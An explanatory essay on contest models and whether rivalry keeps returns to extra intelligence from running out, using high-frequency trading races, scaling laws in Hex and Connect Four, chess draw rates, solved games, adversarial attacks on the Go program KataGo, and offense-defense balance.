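In the difference form, two equal rivals may decide not to compete at all. Hirshleifer gives an example with $k = 0.04$ and a prize of 100. If neither side has spent anything, spending one unit raises a side's chance of winning by $k/4$, or one percentage point. That is worth 1, the same as the unit spent. The curve is steepest at this point, so every further unit adds less than 1 to expected winnings. Spending 10 raises the chance of winning from 50% to just under 60% and adds 9.9, while spending 50 adds only 38. Both sides therefore spend nothing, and each expects to win 50.

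The same holds for any prize up to $4/k$. Neither rival gains by improving, even though they are exactly equal and their odds are as sensitive to strength as they can be. If the price of a unit fell to 0.5, however, it would no longer be stable for both sides to buy nothing. A side facing an opponent with nothing could buy 44 units for 22, win 85% of the time and net 63. So a contest that looks settled while the price of cognition is high may resume when the price falls.

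In Hirshleifer's second example, one side values the prize at 400 and the other at 100, with $k$ still at 0.04. The first side spends about 66, wins 93% of the time and nets about 307. The second spends nothing and wins the other 7% of the time, which gives it 6.7 on average. Spending 66 as well would give it even odds, but its expected winnings would be only 50. Because the second side spends nothing, the first has no reason to spend more than 66.

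In the ratio form with $m = 1$, the first side spends a similar amount, 64. But the second side would have no chance if it spent nothing, so it spends 16 and wins a fifth of the time.

### Falling behind

A rival's effort can make an agent work harder or make it give up. In the ratio form with $m = 1$ and a prize of 100, the best reply to a rival who spends $C_2$ is

$$C_1 = \sqrt{100\,C_2} - C_2$$

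If the rival spends 10, the best reply is to spend 21.6. The best reply peaks at 25, when the rival also spends 25, and then falls. It is 16 when the rival spends 64, and zero when the rival spends 100 or more.

René Kirkegaard (2024) proves in *Log-Supermodular Contests* that this hump shape holds for a large family of contests between two sides whose performance depends on effort and luck. The family includes the standard ratio-form contest and the tournaments that labour economists use to study promotions. If luck affects both sides in the same way, the favourite works harder when the underdog does, but the underdog eases off when the favourite works harder. Each contestant works hardest against an opponent it beats half the time.

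When two equal sides become unequal, the effect on their spending depends on whether one came to value the prize less or the other came to value it more. Take the two laboratories that each spend 25 on a prize of 100. If the prize becomes worth only 50 to one of them, its spending falls to 11 and the other's falls to 22. If the prize instead becomes worth 200 to one of them, this favourite raises its spending to 44, while the underdog cuts its own to 22. Kirkegaard shows that the direction of these changes is the same throughout the family, but their size varies.

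Races with several stages, such as two firms working towards a patent, can discourage a laggard even more. Suppose a prize of 100 goes to whichever firm first wins two rounds, and each round is a ratio-form contest with $m = 1$. If each firm has won once, the last round is the familiar contest in which both spend 25 and net 25 on average. In the second round, one firm is a win ahead. The leader has 75 at stake, because winning gives it the whole prize and losing leaves it in a last round worth 25 to it. The laggard has only 25 at stake, because a win just gets it into that last round. The leader therefore spends about 14 and the laggard less than 5. One early win raises the leader's chance of taking the prize from 50% to 87.5%, even though the firms are equally able.

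This is a problem for the argument that rivalry prevents saturation. Equal rivals have the strongest incentive to improve, but an agent that slips behind has less reason to try to catch up and may soon stop. The leader may then have less reason to keep improving.

The result is less secure when the rivals differ in kind. Kirkegaard gives the example of a product developer whose results vary more because they are better at unconventional ideas. When luck affects the two sides' results differently, the favourite may no longer work harder in response to a rival who does, and a contestant may not work hardest against an equal. Two AI systems of different designs could easily differ in this way.

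### Millionths of a second

High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, have been in a contest of this kind for years. Suppose a firm has a standing offer on a New York exchange to sell shares in a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index, and the price of S&P 500 futures jumps in Chicago. The offer is now too cheap, so the firm rushes to cancel it while other firms rush to buy. Most exchanges process messages one at a time in order of arrival, so only the first to arrive succeeds. Economists call the profit from buying at such out-of-date prices latency arbitrage.

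Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, measured how long price gaps between the Chicago futures and the New York fund lasted. The median gap lasted 97 milliseconds (thousandths of a second) in 2005 and 7 in 2011. Firms spent heavily to get faster, and Romero (2015), in *The Need for (Trading) Speed*, mentions a private project of 2010 that cost $300 million. Yet the profit from a typical gap stayed about the same. A system that reacted in 50 milliseconds would have caught the typical gap in 2005 but been far too slow in 2011. Competition raised the speed a firm needed to capture these profits but did not use them up, and Budish and colleagues put them at about $75 million a year for this one pair of markets.

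That is close to the ratio form's prediction that when strength gets cheaper, rivals become much stronger while the prize and their chances of winning it stay the same. The comparison is loose because the price gaps don't measure the firms' total spending.

Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, measured races between traders directly. Ordinary market data record only the orders that succeed, so they obtained every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange over 43 trading days in 2015. These roughly 2.2 billion messages included failed attempts to buy, sell or cancel. They counted a race when at least two participants sent orders or cancellations for the same share at the same price at almost the same moment, and some succeeded while others failed.

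The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's hundred largest listed companies, had 537 races a day, about one a minute. Most often the winner beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). The average race was worth only about £2, but races made up 22% of trading volume in these shares. The economists estimate that such races are worth about £60 million a year in the UK and around $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets ($2.3 billion to $8.4 billion, depending on how they define a race).

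Six firms won 82% of the races and accounted for 87% of the losses, so even the fastest firms lost often, mostly to each other. This fits a contest among a few near-equals in which slower firms have stopped trying to win. But the equipment is expensive, and that alone might keep the number of serious competitors small. The slower firms still offer to buy and sell, and they supplied 58% of the offers that traders picked off in races.

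Other investors pay for all this, because a firm that expects to lose money on out-of-date offers sets less attractive prices for everyone. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that eliminating latency arbitrage would reduce investors' cost of trading by 17%. They don't regard electronic trading as a waste overall, since trading costs have fallen a great deal since people traded on exchange floors. But most of that fall seems to have come by the mid-2000s, and firms went on competing over ever smaller amounts of time. The private return to faster trading persisted even though the collective return appears to have largely saturated.

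More recent figures come from Eurex, a derivatives exchange run by Deutsche Börse. Deutsche Börse's *Insights into Trading System Dynamics* (2025) gives 2,787 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) as the shortest possible time between Eurex's outgoing market data and an incoming order, because the exchange's own equipment takes that long. For the most active products, around ten participants reacted in less than 2,830 nanoseconds. That is within 43 nanoseconds of the minimum, about the time light takes to travel 13 metres. The most common winning margin in London was more than a hundred times longer, though the exchanges are different and a margin between two traders isn't the same as a reaction time.

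Tiny leads can still decide who wins. Deutsche Börse found that when two messages entered the same network switch more than 3 nanoseconds apart, the later one never overtook the earlier. In the ratio and difference forms, this corresponds to extremely high decisiveness. Mosaic Finance, a French trading firm, told regulators that some competitors had gained up to 6.4 nanoseconds by a method it considered illegitimate. Mosaic said this made them four times as likely to be first, according to Global Trading's *Eurex's frames-to-packet switch amounts to a CST ban, sources say*. Among ten equally fast firms, that would raise a firm's chance from 10% to 40%. Mosaic put the cost to other traders at up to €100 million. Mosaic is a competitor with a complaint, and Eurex disputes its description of the method, so these figures are weak evidence about the money and more useful as a sign of how small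 a lead traders think is worth fighting over.

### Is a faster trader a smarter one?

Speed is a poor stand-in for cognition in one important respect. Aquilina and colleagues define latency arbitrage as an opportunity so mechanical and obvious that catching it is mainly a matter of speed. Everyone sees the same price change and knows how to respond, so a deeper understanding of the market doesn't help a trading system that arrives second, although the firms still need skilled engineers.

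Extra thought could even make a firm lose. If it took 20 microseconds for an additional calculation, it would lose any London race that it would otherwise have won by the most common margin, 5 to 10 microseconds. In a letter to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives in the United States, Budish and colleagues argued that continuous trading encourages firms to make their code less robust for the sake of speed. So rivalry kept the return to speed from saturating, but it may have reduced the return to careful reasoning.

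Judgement still matters somewhat. Aquilina and colleagues found that the winner lost money in about a fifth of the London races, measured against the market price one second later. A firm that could identify those races in advance, and do so quickly enough, would gain by avoiding them.

Traders who predict prices over longer periods are a closer match for the argument about cognition. Aquilina and colleagues quote Robert Mercer, a former co-head of the investment firm Renaissance Technologies, as saying the firm was right 50.75% of the time, which he considered enough to make billions. In chess, a lead of about five Elo points gives the same expected score. Tiny advantages in prediction can be worth a lot when a firm uses them on a huge number of trades. But we can't work out from a single success rate what another point of accuracy would be worth, or how quickly competitors would take the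 advantage away.

### What a tiny lead is worth in a batch auction

Budish and colleagues blame the race for speed on the exchange's rules. They propose frequent batch auctions, in which the exchange collects orders for a short period, such as a tenth of a second, then carries out all matching trades at a single price.

This makes a small lead almost worthless. Suppose one firm is 10 microseconds faster than another. Under continuous trading, it always wins a race for the same out-of-date offer. In a batch auction, it beats the slower firm only if the news arrives so late in the period that its own order makes the deadline and the other's doesn't. That happens when the news falls within one particular stretch of 10 microseconds. If the period lasts a tenth of a second and the news is equally likely to come at any moment, the chance is

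$$\frac{0.00001}{0.1} = \frac{1}{10{,}000}$$

The rest of the time both orders are in the same batch, and the firms have to compete on price. If a share is now worth £10.03 and an out-of-date offer still prices it at £10.00, several firms will bid nearly £10.03, leaving the winner little profit. The firm that made the offer will also usually have had time to cancel it. A trader who correctly judges that the share is really worth £10.05 could still make money, because competitors who don't know this would not bid that high. So the auction would remove most of the return to speed but not the return to judgement.

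A lead matters more often when batches are closer together. If batches ran every 20 microseconds instead of every tenth of a second, the same 10-microsecond lead would be decisive half the time.

The Taiwan Stock Exchange provides a rare test in the opposite direction. On 23 March 2020, it switched from auctions every five seconds to continuous trading. Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko (2021), in *On the Effects of Continuous Trading*, compared the shares of its 100 largest companies with similar shares in South Korea. After the switch, firms that posted offers in Taiwan lost more to better-informed or faster traders. Trading costs rose for the most heavily traded shares, but other savings cancelled out the increase for the least traded ones. Trading volume rose, probably because of latency arbitrage. Prices became more accurate by some measures but not others, so there was no clear public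 benefit to offset the higher costs.

The trading firm Citadel Securities interpreted the same event very differently. Its *Market Lens Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) compared Taiwan with Hong Kong and found more trading, smaller gaps between buying and selling prices, and more stable prices under the continuous system. Citadel Securities trades in these markets, so it has an interest in the answer. The pandemic also makes any comparison uncertain, because it was disrupting markets everywhere when Taiwan made the change. Indriawan and colleagues tried to address this by repeating their analysis over periods further from the outbreak, and their results held. Their measure of losses to faster traders also tests the predicted effect of continuous trading more directly than overall volume or price stability does.

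Both studies found that trading volume rose, which helps explain why exchanges have been slow to adopt batch auctions. Exchanges earn more when people trade more, so an exchange that ended the race would give up some of its income.

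## Do returns run out as play approaches perfection?

The rules of a board game limit skill, much as the exchange's own equipment limits speed at Eurex, where the fastest traders are close to that limit. Perfect play means always choosing a move that secures the best result the opponent can't prevent, and nobody can improve on it. If two rivals keep getting better at the same game, extra thinking must eventually become worthless to both. In several games that computers have learned from scratch, returns hold up until play is nearly perfect and then stop. In chess they fade much earlier, because stronger players draw more of their games.

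### Hex and the ceiling

In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped grid, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. There are no draws. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 using AlphaZero, a method in which a neural network learns a game purely by playing against itself. Jones saved 2,800 copies at various stages of training and had them play each other, with each copy moving first in half its games. Jones set perfect play at zero on the Elo scale, using MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, as the reference.

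Models with very little training played no better than chance. After that, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo points until the models reached perfect play and their ratings stopped rising. The best models split their games evenly with MoHex, and more compute could not have improved that result. Jones had wondered whether ratings would jump when a model discovered some key insight, but found only smooth progress.

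Dividing the slope by 400 gives the exponent in the ratio formula, so $m$ is 1.25 when compute is the resource. With twice its rival's compute, a model should win

$$\frac{2^{1.25}}{2^{1.25}+1} \approx 70\%$$

of its games. Jones puts the figure at roughly two thirds and compares it with a toy model suggested by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, which works like the innovation tournament. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins, so a player with twice the compute wins two times in three. If Hex works this way, a better-trained player simply has a larger pool of strategies to pick from.

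Jones allows that the match may be a coincidence, and results from other games suggest it is. In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) trained AlphaZero on Connect Four and Pentago, a five-in-a-row game in which players also rotate parts of the board. They found an exponent of 0.55 in both, so a model with twice the compute wins only about 59% of the points. They don't know why compute helps so much more in Hex. The networks differed as well as the games, since Jones made the networks deeper as well as wider.

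Neumann and Gros also measured how far each of their Connect Four models fell short of perfect play, which they could do because a computer can work out the perfect move in any position. As they enlarged the neural network, ratings followed the same straight trend until the models were within about 10 Elo points of perfect play.

Between equal rivals, one more Elo point adds as much to the expected score near perfect play as anywhere else, but there are fewer points left to gain. Suppose two equal rivals are both 100 points short of perfection. If one perfects its play and the other doesn't improve, its expected score rises from 50% to 64%. If both are only 10 points short, perfecting its play raises its expected score only to 51.4%.

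Even under the same rules, perfect play takes more compute on a larger board. Jones found that each step up in board size multiplied the compute needed by about seven. Perfect play on a 9×9 board took a little under three hours of training on one graphics card. If the trend continued beyond the sizes Jones tested, an 11×11 board would need about 49 times as much compute and a 19×19 board about 280 million times as much.

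Players can also use compute to think longer about each move. On the 9×9 board, a model with ten times the training of another could match it with about one fifteenth of the thinking. Given the 500-point slope, doubling thinking time therefore adds roughly 130 Elo points, although this gain also levels off eventually for any given model.

### A contest laid over a solitary task

More recent work finds a similar trend in games without an opponent. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, trained agents on Starpilot, a shooting game, and Craftax, a survival game. They simulated matches by having two agents play the same level separately and counting the higher score as a win. For each tenfold increase in compute, ratings rose by 241 Elo points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax. That makes $m$ about 0.6, close to the figure for Connect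 Four.

The ratings were much easier to predict than the agents' average scores. One difference is that a simulated match ignores the margin, so an agent that always scores one point more than another wins every time. Elo can therefore rise steadily even if extra compute stops being valuable for the task itself. One more point might be of little use to an agent that cared only about its score, but it could decide who wins if a prize went to whichever agent scored higher.

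Zheng and colleagues argue that not every environment has scaling laws. In Craftax, the best model size didn't grow steadily with compute, even though the overall trend looked smooth.

### How draws flatten chess

Nobody has solved chess, yet the returns to extra thinking have already fallen a long way. In October 2021 Schröder (2021), on rebel13.nl, made eleven chess programs play against copies of themselves that had twice as long to think. These are the results for four of them:

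| Program | Approximate rating | Elo gain, 1 to 2 seconds a move | Draws | Elo gain, 8 to 16 seconds a move | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit 2.1 | 2700 | 121 | 39% | 112 | 44% |
| Stockfish 11 | 3500 | 88 | 65% | 54 | 76% |
| Komodo Dragon 2.5 | 3650 | 52 | 76% | 24 | 92% |
| Stockfish 14 | 3700 | 38 | 84% | 24 | 89% |

Fruit, the weakest of the four engines, scored 67% with double the time, about what the toy model of random numbers predicts. Stockfish 14 scored 55%. In the ratio formula, the exponent for thinking time falls from about 1.0 for Fruit to 0.3 for Stockfish 14, and to 0.2 once Stockfish already has eight seconds a move. The decline isn't perfectly regular, probably because of noise. Stockfish 14 gained 15 points from four to eight seconds and 24 from eight to sixteen.

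Stockfish 14 was still well short of perfect play. With sixteen times as long to think, it scored 67% against its one-second copy, so the one-second copy must have been making mistakes. But Stockfish needed four doublings of thinking time to gain what Fruit gained from one.

The effect of draws is easy to separate out. Let $D$ be the chance of a draw and $q$ the stronger side's chance of winning when the game does have a winner. Its expected score is then

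$$E = \frac{D}{2} + (1-D)\,q$$

At parity $q$ is one half, so a small change in $D$ does not affect $E$. A small increase in strength therefore raises $E$ by $(1-D)$ times the increase in $q$. If 84% of games end in draws, that increase in strength raises $E$ by only 16% as much as it would if every game had a winner and $q$ responded in the same way.

Improvements could keep their value if $q$ became much more sensitive as draws became more common, but in Schröder's results it became only slightly more so. The scores and draw rates imply that, with double the time, Fruit won 78% of the games that had a winner and Stockfish 14 won 84%. But only 16% of the Stockfish games had a winner, compared with 61% of the Fruit games.

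Other contests can have many draws without losing their incentives. Vesperoni and Yıldızparlak (2019), in *Contests with draws*, give the example of two candidates for promotion, one of whom must outperform the other on both of two tasks to win, with a split result counting as a draw. Suppose the two laboratories from the earlier examples compete this way for a prize of 100, with a ratio-form contest with $m = 1$ for each task, and each laboratory has the same strength on both tasks. When the laboratories are equal, half of all contests end in a draw, but each laboratory still spends 25, the same as in a single contest without draws. A lead helps on both tasks, so $q$ is twice as sensitive to strength, which exactly offsets the effect of the draws. Vesperoni and Yıldızparlak find that the possibility of a draw can even make two rivals spend more, because a slight advantage may no longer be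 enough to win.

In their model, however, two equal rivals draw just as often when both are strong as when both are weak. Two chess programs draw more often as both improve, which is much worse for the argument about rivalry, because staying level with an improving opponent doesn't preserve the incentive.

### Correspondence chess

Correspondence chess players may spend days or weeks on a move and use engines freely, so their games show what happens when both sides have far more thinking time than in any ordinary match. The Washington Times (2016) reported that 87% of games in the 28th world championship final were drawn. The winner, Leonardo Ljubicic, still won four games and lost none.

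Wins had almost disappeared by the 32nd final, which ended in 2022. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) counted only one ordinary win in 120 games, after excluding a clerical error and the games of a player who seemed to have forfeited nearly all of them. The champion, Jon Edwards, spent thousands of hours trying to win one particular game and still drew it.

Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, describes how all that work used to win games. In 2017, he beat the Russian correspondence champion after playing a surprise move that engines had missed because, at first glance, it seemed to lose a piece. Edwards thinks neural-network engines have since made such discoveries much rarer, and he reports that strong events now regularly end without a single win.

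The 50-move rule also limited Edwards. In one game of the final, he manoeuvred for 37 moves to make his opponent advance a pawn by one square. He believed he could force it forward again, but that would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and after 50 the opponent may claim a draw. He tried another plan and drew. With a longer limit he might have won, so at least some of the value of his planning depended on where the rules set the limit.

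Later finals have had an even higher share of draws. The 33rd ended in August 2025 with 126 draws and 10 wins, and all 10 wins followed the sudden death of a former champion, A. S. Dronov (Tani, 2025, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*). Ten players shared the title. In the 34th final, all the games finished so far, 54% of the total, were draws (Tani, 2026, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*). In *Not all draws are the same* (2025), the correspondence grandmaster Arno Nickel puts the draw rate at around 98% for many tournaments.

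Here returns have saturated between comparably capable rivals, contrary to the argument that rivalry prevents this. A player who gave up engines would presumably start losing, so there is still an incentive to keep up. But a player who already has a good engine and plenty of time gains almost nothing from a better one, and so has little incentive to get ahead.

People don't necessarily stop competing when returns run out. Organisers couldn't find 17 qualified players willing to enter the 34th final and had to start it with 15, yet entries for the championship's preliminary round rose by 23% in 2026. People may enjoy the game or want the titles that lower rounds offer, so the number of entrants is a poor measure of what extra skill is worth.

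### Lopsided openings

The Top Chess Engine Championship has the same problem. According to The Spectator, its organisers start games from risky, unbalanced positions to avoid an endless series of draws. To keep this fair, the programs play each opening twice, once from each side. *Season 27 superfinal statistics* (2025) reports a draw rate of 47% for that season's final, for which Jeroen Noomen chose the openings.

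According to results collected by the chess news site Chessdom, 81 of 100 games were draws in the finals of Seasons 14 and 16, played in 2018 and 2019. In the Season 29 final, in early 2026, only 36 were. Stockfish beat a newcomer called Reckless by 59 points to 41, with 41 wins and 23 losses. The programs were far stronger by then, so strength alone doesn't determine how many games are drawn.

A balanced opening leaves each side far from losing, so a strong player can make several small errors and still draw. An unbalanced opening starts the game close to the border between a draw and a loss, where one of those errors may be enough to lose, so small differences in skill matter again.

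The number of wins exaggerates this effect, though. When an opening gives White a large advantage, each program may win with White, and the two games cancel out. Between Season 16 and Season 29, the number of games with a winner rose from 19 to 64, but Stockfish's final lead only rose from 9 wins to 18. This comparison is rough because Stockfish faced a different opponent each time.

Unbalanced openings can't separate two programs that play perfectly. Each would get the same result from the better side of the board, so every pair of games would end level. Organisers can choose positions that leave more room for error, but a program still couldn't win a pair of games against an opponent that makes no errors.

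Correspondence players are now experimenting too. A tournament that began in November 2025 is testing a scoring system by Venceslav Rutar, a retired physicist. When a game is drawn, a player with more material can get three points to the opponent's one, while an equal draw gives each two. The system is meant to reward advantages too small to win a game. In a separate event, players begin from openings like those of the engine championship, and one entrant expects few draws, according to the forum thread *ICCF tries to value draws* (2025). Both experiments could increase the returns to better analysis even if the players don't improve.

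A tournament organiser wants the stronger player to win and can keep changing the rules until that happens. Companies or states in conflict usually have no such organiser, so if they reach a stalemate, an outsider won't necessarily move them to a position where skill matters more.

### Opponents that nobody can beat

Programs can now play a few games perfectly. Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues announced in 2007 that they had solved checkers after years of computation, and that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. Hiroki Takizawa reported the same result for Othello in 2023. A program that follows one of these solutions from the start never loses, however capable its opponent is.

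Returns can also run out in games with hidden cards and luck. In 2015 Michael Bowling and colleagues essentially solved heads-up limit hold'em, a form of poker with two players and fixed bet sizes. Their program, Cepheus, plays a strategy very close to an equilibrium, which is a pair of strategies such that neither player could do better by changing only their own. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy can't lose on average, provided that the players take turns as dealer. Even the best possible opponent would win less than a thousandth of a big blind per hand from Cepheus on average (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets).

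So in a two-player game, one perfect player is enough to limit the other's returns. An agent facing Cepheus has good reason to learn to play about as well as Cepheus, but further insight into poker won't earn it a worthwhile profit. This isn't guaranteed with three or more players, because two of them can hurt a third who plays an equilibrium strategy.

Even after a game has been solved, a player may gain a lot by understanding a particular opponent's mistakes. In rock-paper-scissors, choosing at random breaks even against everyone, including someone who always plays rock, but a player who noticed that habit would play paper and win every time. Rivals who keep improving remove such mistakes, so in this case a better rival makes further intelligence less valuable.

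### When strength isn't a single number

All of this assumes that strength can be measured on a single scale. Jones notes that the Elo system makes the same assumption, and that its ratings can be entirely uninformative in a game like rock-paper-scissors. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, no list of ratings can predict all three results.

In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020), Wojciech Czarnecki and colleagues compared the strategies in a game to a spinning top. Height represents skill, and the width at each height represents how many strategies of about that skill beat each other in cycles. The top is wide in the middle and narrow at its upper tip. Moderately good players can therefore gain a lot by picking the right counter to a particular opponent, while near perfection general skill matters more and results are less surprising. The researchers found roughly this shape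 in a range of games, from tic-tac-toe to StarCraft II.

A Go program can be superhuman and still be far from perfect play. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, an open-source Go program much stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), they reported that it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength. Its main method was to get KataGo to form a large ring of stones, which KataGo evaluated as safe until it was too late to save them. The specialised program was otherwise poor at Go and lost to human amateurs. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, learned the method and used it to beat similar programs without a computer's help.

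Repairing the weakness was difficult. KataGo's developers began training it on positions from the attack. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested that defence, along with repeated rounds of attack and repair and a different kind of neural network. The defences helped against attacks the programs had already faced, but new specialised opponents beat each defended program in most games. Many of the new attacks were variations on the same ring.

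An opponent of low general strength found a way to beat KataGo in nearly every game, even though KataGo would have seemed safe judging by ratings alone. Against human professionals, it had almost nothing left to gain, much like Komodo against Carlsen. An AI system with rivals that search for its weaknesses therefore has a reason to keep examining its own play, even when it has a huge lead. However, the attackers had an important advantage because they could train against a fixed copy of KataGo for as long as they liked, whereas a real rival might keep its system secret or change it in the meantime.

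The results also weaken the link between parity and returns. General improvements that raise an Elo rating may do little against a specialised opponent, while one narrow repair may change the result completely. The value of either change depends on the strategies both sides are using, so equal ratings aren't enough to predict it.

### From boards to open-ended conflict

Rivals outside games can often expand what they compete over and invent new ways to compete, whereas chess players are limited to a fixed board and set of pieces. A company that can no longer improve its product may design another one, and an army that can't break through a defensive line may develop a weapon that flies over it. Each side's inventions also give the other something new to understand, as clever neighbours do in Humphrey's account of animal intelligence.

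The Hex results allow a rough estimate of how quickly a contest must grow to keep returns from running out. If the rivals' compute grew tenfold each year and perfect play needed seven times as much compute for each increase in board size, they could master the next size about every ten months. If the board also grew by one size every ten months, they would stay equally far from perfect play and returns would never run out. If it grew more slowly, they would eventually reach perfect play. No one has measured the equivalent rate for business or war. High-frequency trading suggests that it can be slow, since firms spent years competing over ever smaller fractions of a second in essentially the same contest.

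Real conflicts also differ in how much a stalemate is worth. Chess awards half a point for a draw by convention. A country defending its territory might be almost as happy with a stalemate as with a victory, while a company running out of money might find it nearly as bad as defeat. The company would therefore value breaking the deadlock more, but that doesn't help if further improvement can't break it.

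A small advantage can decide a series even when nearly every game is a draw. With sixteen seconds a move against eight, Stockfish 14 won about 9 games in a hundred and lost 2. At those rates, it would win a 100-game match about 98% of the time. In a war that happens only once, the stronger side can't add up small advantages over repeated contests.

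## Does an advantage to the defender flatten the contest?

An attacker often has to be much stronger than a defender to have a good chance of winning. A long-standing military rule of thumb, for example, is that an attacking force must outnumber the defenders three to one at the point where it tries to break through. When defenders have such an advantage, a small improvement is worth less to either of two equally strong rivals and is worth most to an attacker that is already well ahead.

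To put this into the ratio formula, we multiply the defender's side by a number $d$:

$$p = \frac{a^m}{a^m + d\,b^m}$$

Here $p$ is the attacker's chance of winning, and $a$ and $b$ are the attacker's and the defender's strengths. Defence here means making an attack fail, not threatening to retaliate. The slope for a percentage improvement is still $m\,p(1-p)$, which equals $m\,d/(1+d)^2$ when the two sides are equally strong.

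| Defender's multiplier $d$ | Attacker's chance at equal strength | Gain from a 1% improvement (percentage points) | Strength ratio for an even chance, $m=1$ | Same, $m=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.25$m$ | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 9.1% | 0.083$m$ | 10 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.0098$m$ | 100 | 10 |

A 1% improvement by the attacker raises its chance of success only slightly, and a 1% improvement by the defender lowers that chance by the same amount, so neither side has much reason to get slightly better.

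### Where the steep part goes

The multiplier moves the steep part of the curve but doesn't remove it. The slope still peaks at $m/4$, when the attacker has an even chance, but this now happens at

$$\frac{a}{b} = d^{1/m}$$

On the Elo scale, a multiplier of 10 equals a 400-point head start for the defender, and a multiplier of 100 equals 800 points.

With $m = 1$ and $d = 10$, an attacker that grows from equal strength to ten times the defender's raises its chance of winning from 9% to 50%. Without the defender's advantage, the same growth would raise it from 50% to 91%, also a gain of 41 percentage points. With the advantage, however, the last 1% of improvement raises the attacker's chance the most, rather than the first. An attacker that expects its rival to match every step therefore has little reason to begin, while one that expects to get far ahead may have as much reason as it would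 without the defender's advantage.

How much a defender's advantage reduces the value of a small improvement depends heavily on decisiveness, $m$. Suppose an attacker needs three times the defender's strength for an even chance. If $m$ is 1, then $d$ is 3, and a small improvement when the two sides are equally strong keeps 75% of the value it would have without the defender's advantage. If $m$ is 3.42, Hwang's estimate for battles in the Second World War, then $d$ is about 43 and the same improvement keeps only 9%.

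Rivals also spend less when defence is easy. Suppose an attacker tries to seize a prize of 100 from a defender, with $m = 1$ and each unit of strength costing 1. Each side spends 25 if $d$ is 1, about 8 if $d$ is 10, and about 1 if $d$ is 100. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* reaches a similar result with a model of two states that choose how heavily to arm. Both states do best when the defender has a strong advantage, because a few arms are enough to keep the peace. They do worst when the attacker has a moderate advantage, because they have to arm heavily and any war is large.

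### Half a wall

The multiplier treats the defender's advantage as fixed, but Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that it can change as both sides invest more. A wall along half a border does little good if the attacker can walk round it, so a wall along the whole border is much more than twice as useful. France didn't extend its Maginot Line of fortifications along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany planned its invasion to take advantage of this. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that the defenders would have done better with twice the resources on both sides.

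Their model of an invasion has a front with ten points where the attacker might strike. At most one division can usefully fight at each point, and the attacker needs twice the defender's force to break through. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly. Suppose each side has two divisions. The attacker sends one to each of two points, where each meets a fifth of a division and loses two fifths of its strength, so a total of 1.2 divisions get through. If each side has five divisions, however, the defender has half a division at every point and nothing gets through.

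So as both armies grow, the attacker gains at first and the defender gains later. After that, even a huge lead in numbers doesn't help the attacker, because only one division fits at each point and half a division is enough to stop it. The attacker does worse here than under the ratio formula, where a large enough lead always gives it an even chance.

Garfinkel and Dafoe illustrate this with the Normandy landings. The Allies' deceptions made Germany spread its troops along the coast, and the Allies then concentrated theirs on five beaches. With far more troops on both sides, Germany could have defended every plausible beach more comfortably, while the Allies already had congestion on one of theirs. With far fewer, the Allies might not have landed enough men to achieve anything.

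Four conditions together guarantee this pattern. A fully defended point must be almost impossible to attack successfully. The defender must eventually be able to defend every point fully, and until then the defense must have gaps. Finally, the attack as a whole must achieve something if it succeeds at any point, and nothing if it fails at every point.

Missile attacks on a ship probably fail the second condition. If each interceptor has a 90% chance of stopping its missile, then on average one missile gets through when both sides fire ten, and a hundred get through when both fire a thousand. The defender can't build a solid wall of interceptors, because they would get in each other's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe are less sure about swarms of drones, which can hover in place and take on several attackers in turn.

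### A limited supply of flaws

They apply the same reasoning to software vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let an attacker misuse a program. A program has $N$ flaws, the attacker finds $A$ of them at random and the defender finds $D$. The attacker can use only those that the defender missed, so the expected number of usable flaws is

$$A\left(1-\frac{D}{N}\right)$$

For a program with 100 flaws, this gives:

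| Flaws found by each side | Usable to the attacker | Attacker's gain from one more find | Usable flaws removed by one more defensive find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 50 | 25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 90 | 9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each flaw the defender finds is worth more when the attacker is finding more flaws too, but the defender's progress makes the attacker's skill at finding them less valuable. Rivalry therefore keeps the defender's returns up until the last flaw is gone, when both sides' returns fall to zero.

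This assumes that the two sides search independently. Suppose instead that both find flaws in the same order, from easiest to hardest. An attacker that finds no more flaws than the defender then gains nothing, but one that finds more can use every extra flaw. Garfinkel and Dafoe think that advanced search tools might overlap more than people do in the flaws they find, and they show that overlap favours the defender. This holds when both sides put in equal effort, but overlap also gives an equally good attacker more to gain from finding slightly more flaws than the defender, as long as there are flaws left to find.

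Defenders have an advantage because they can search a program before they release it. If they could find nearly every flaw at that stage, no one would gain much from searching more cleverly.

### A hundred thousand in a year

AI tools have made searching for security flaws much easier. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 newly recorded flaws by 13 November 2026. Another organisation counted 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck thinks AI-assisted searching accounts for most of what it is seeing.

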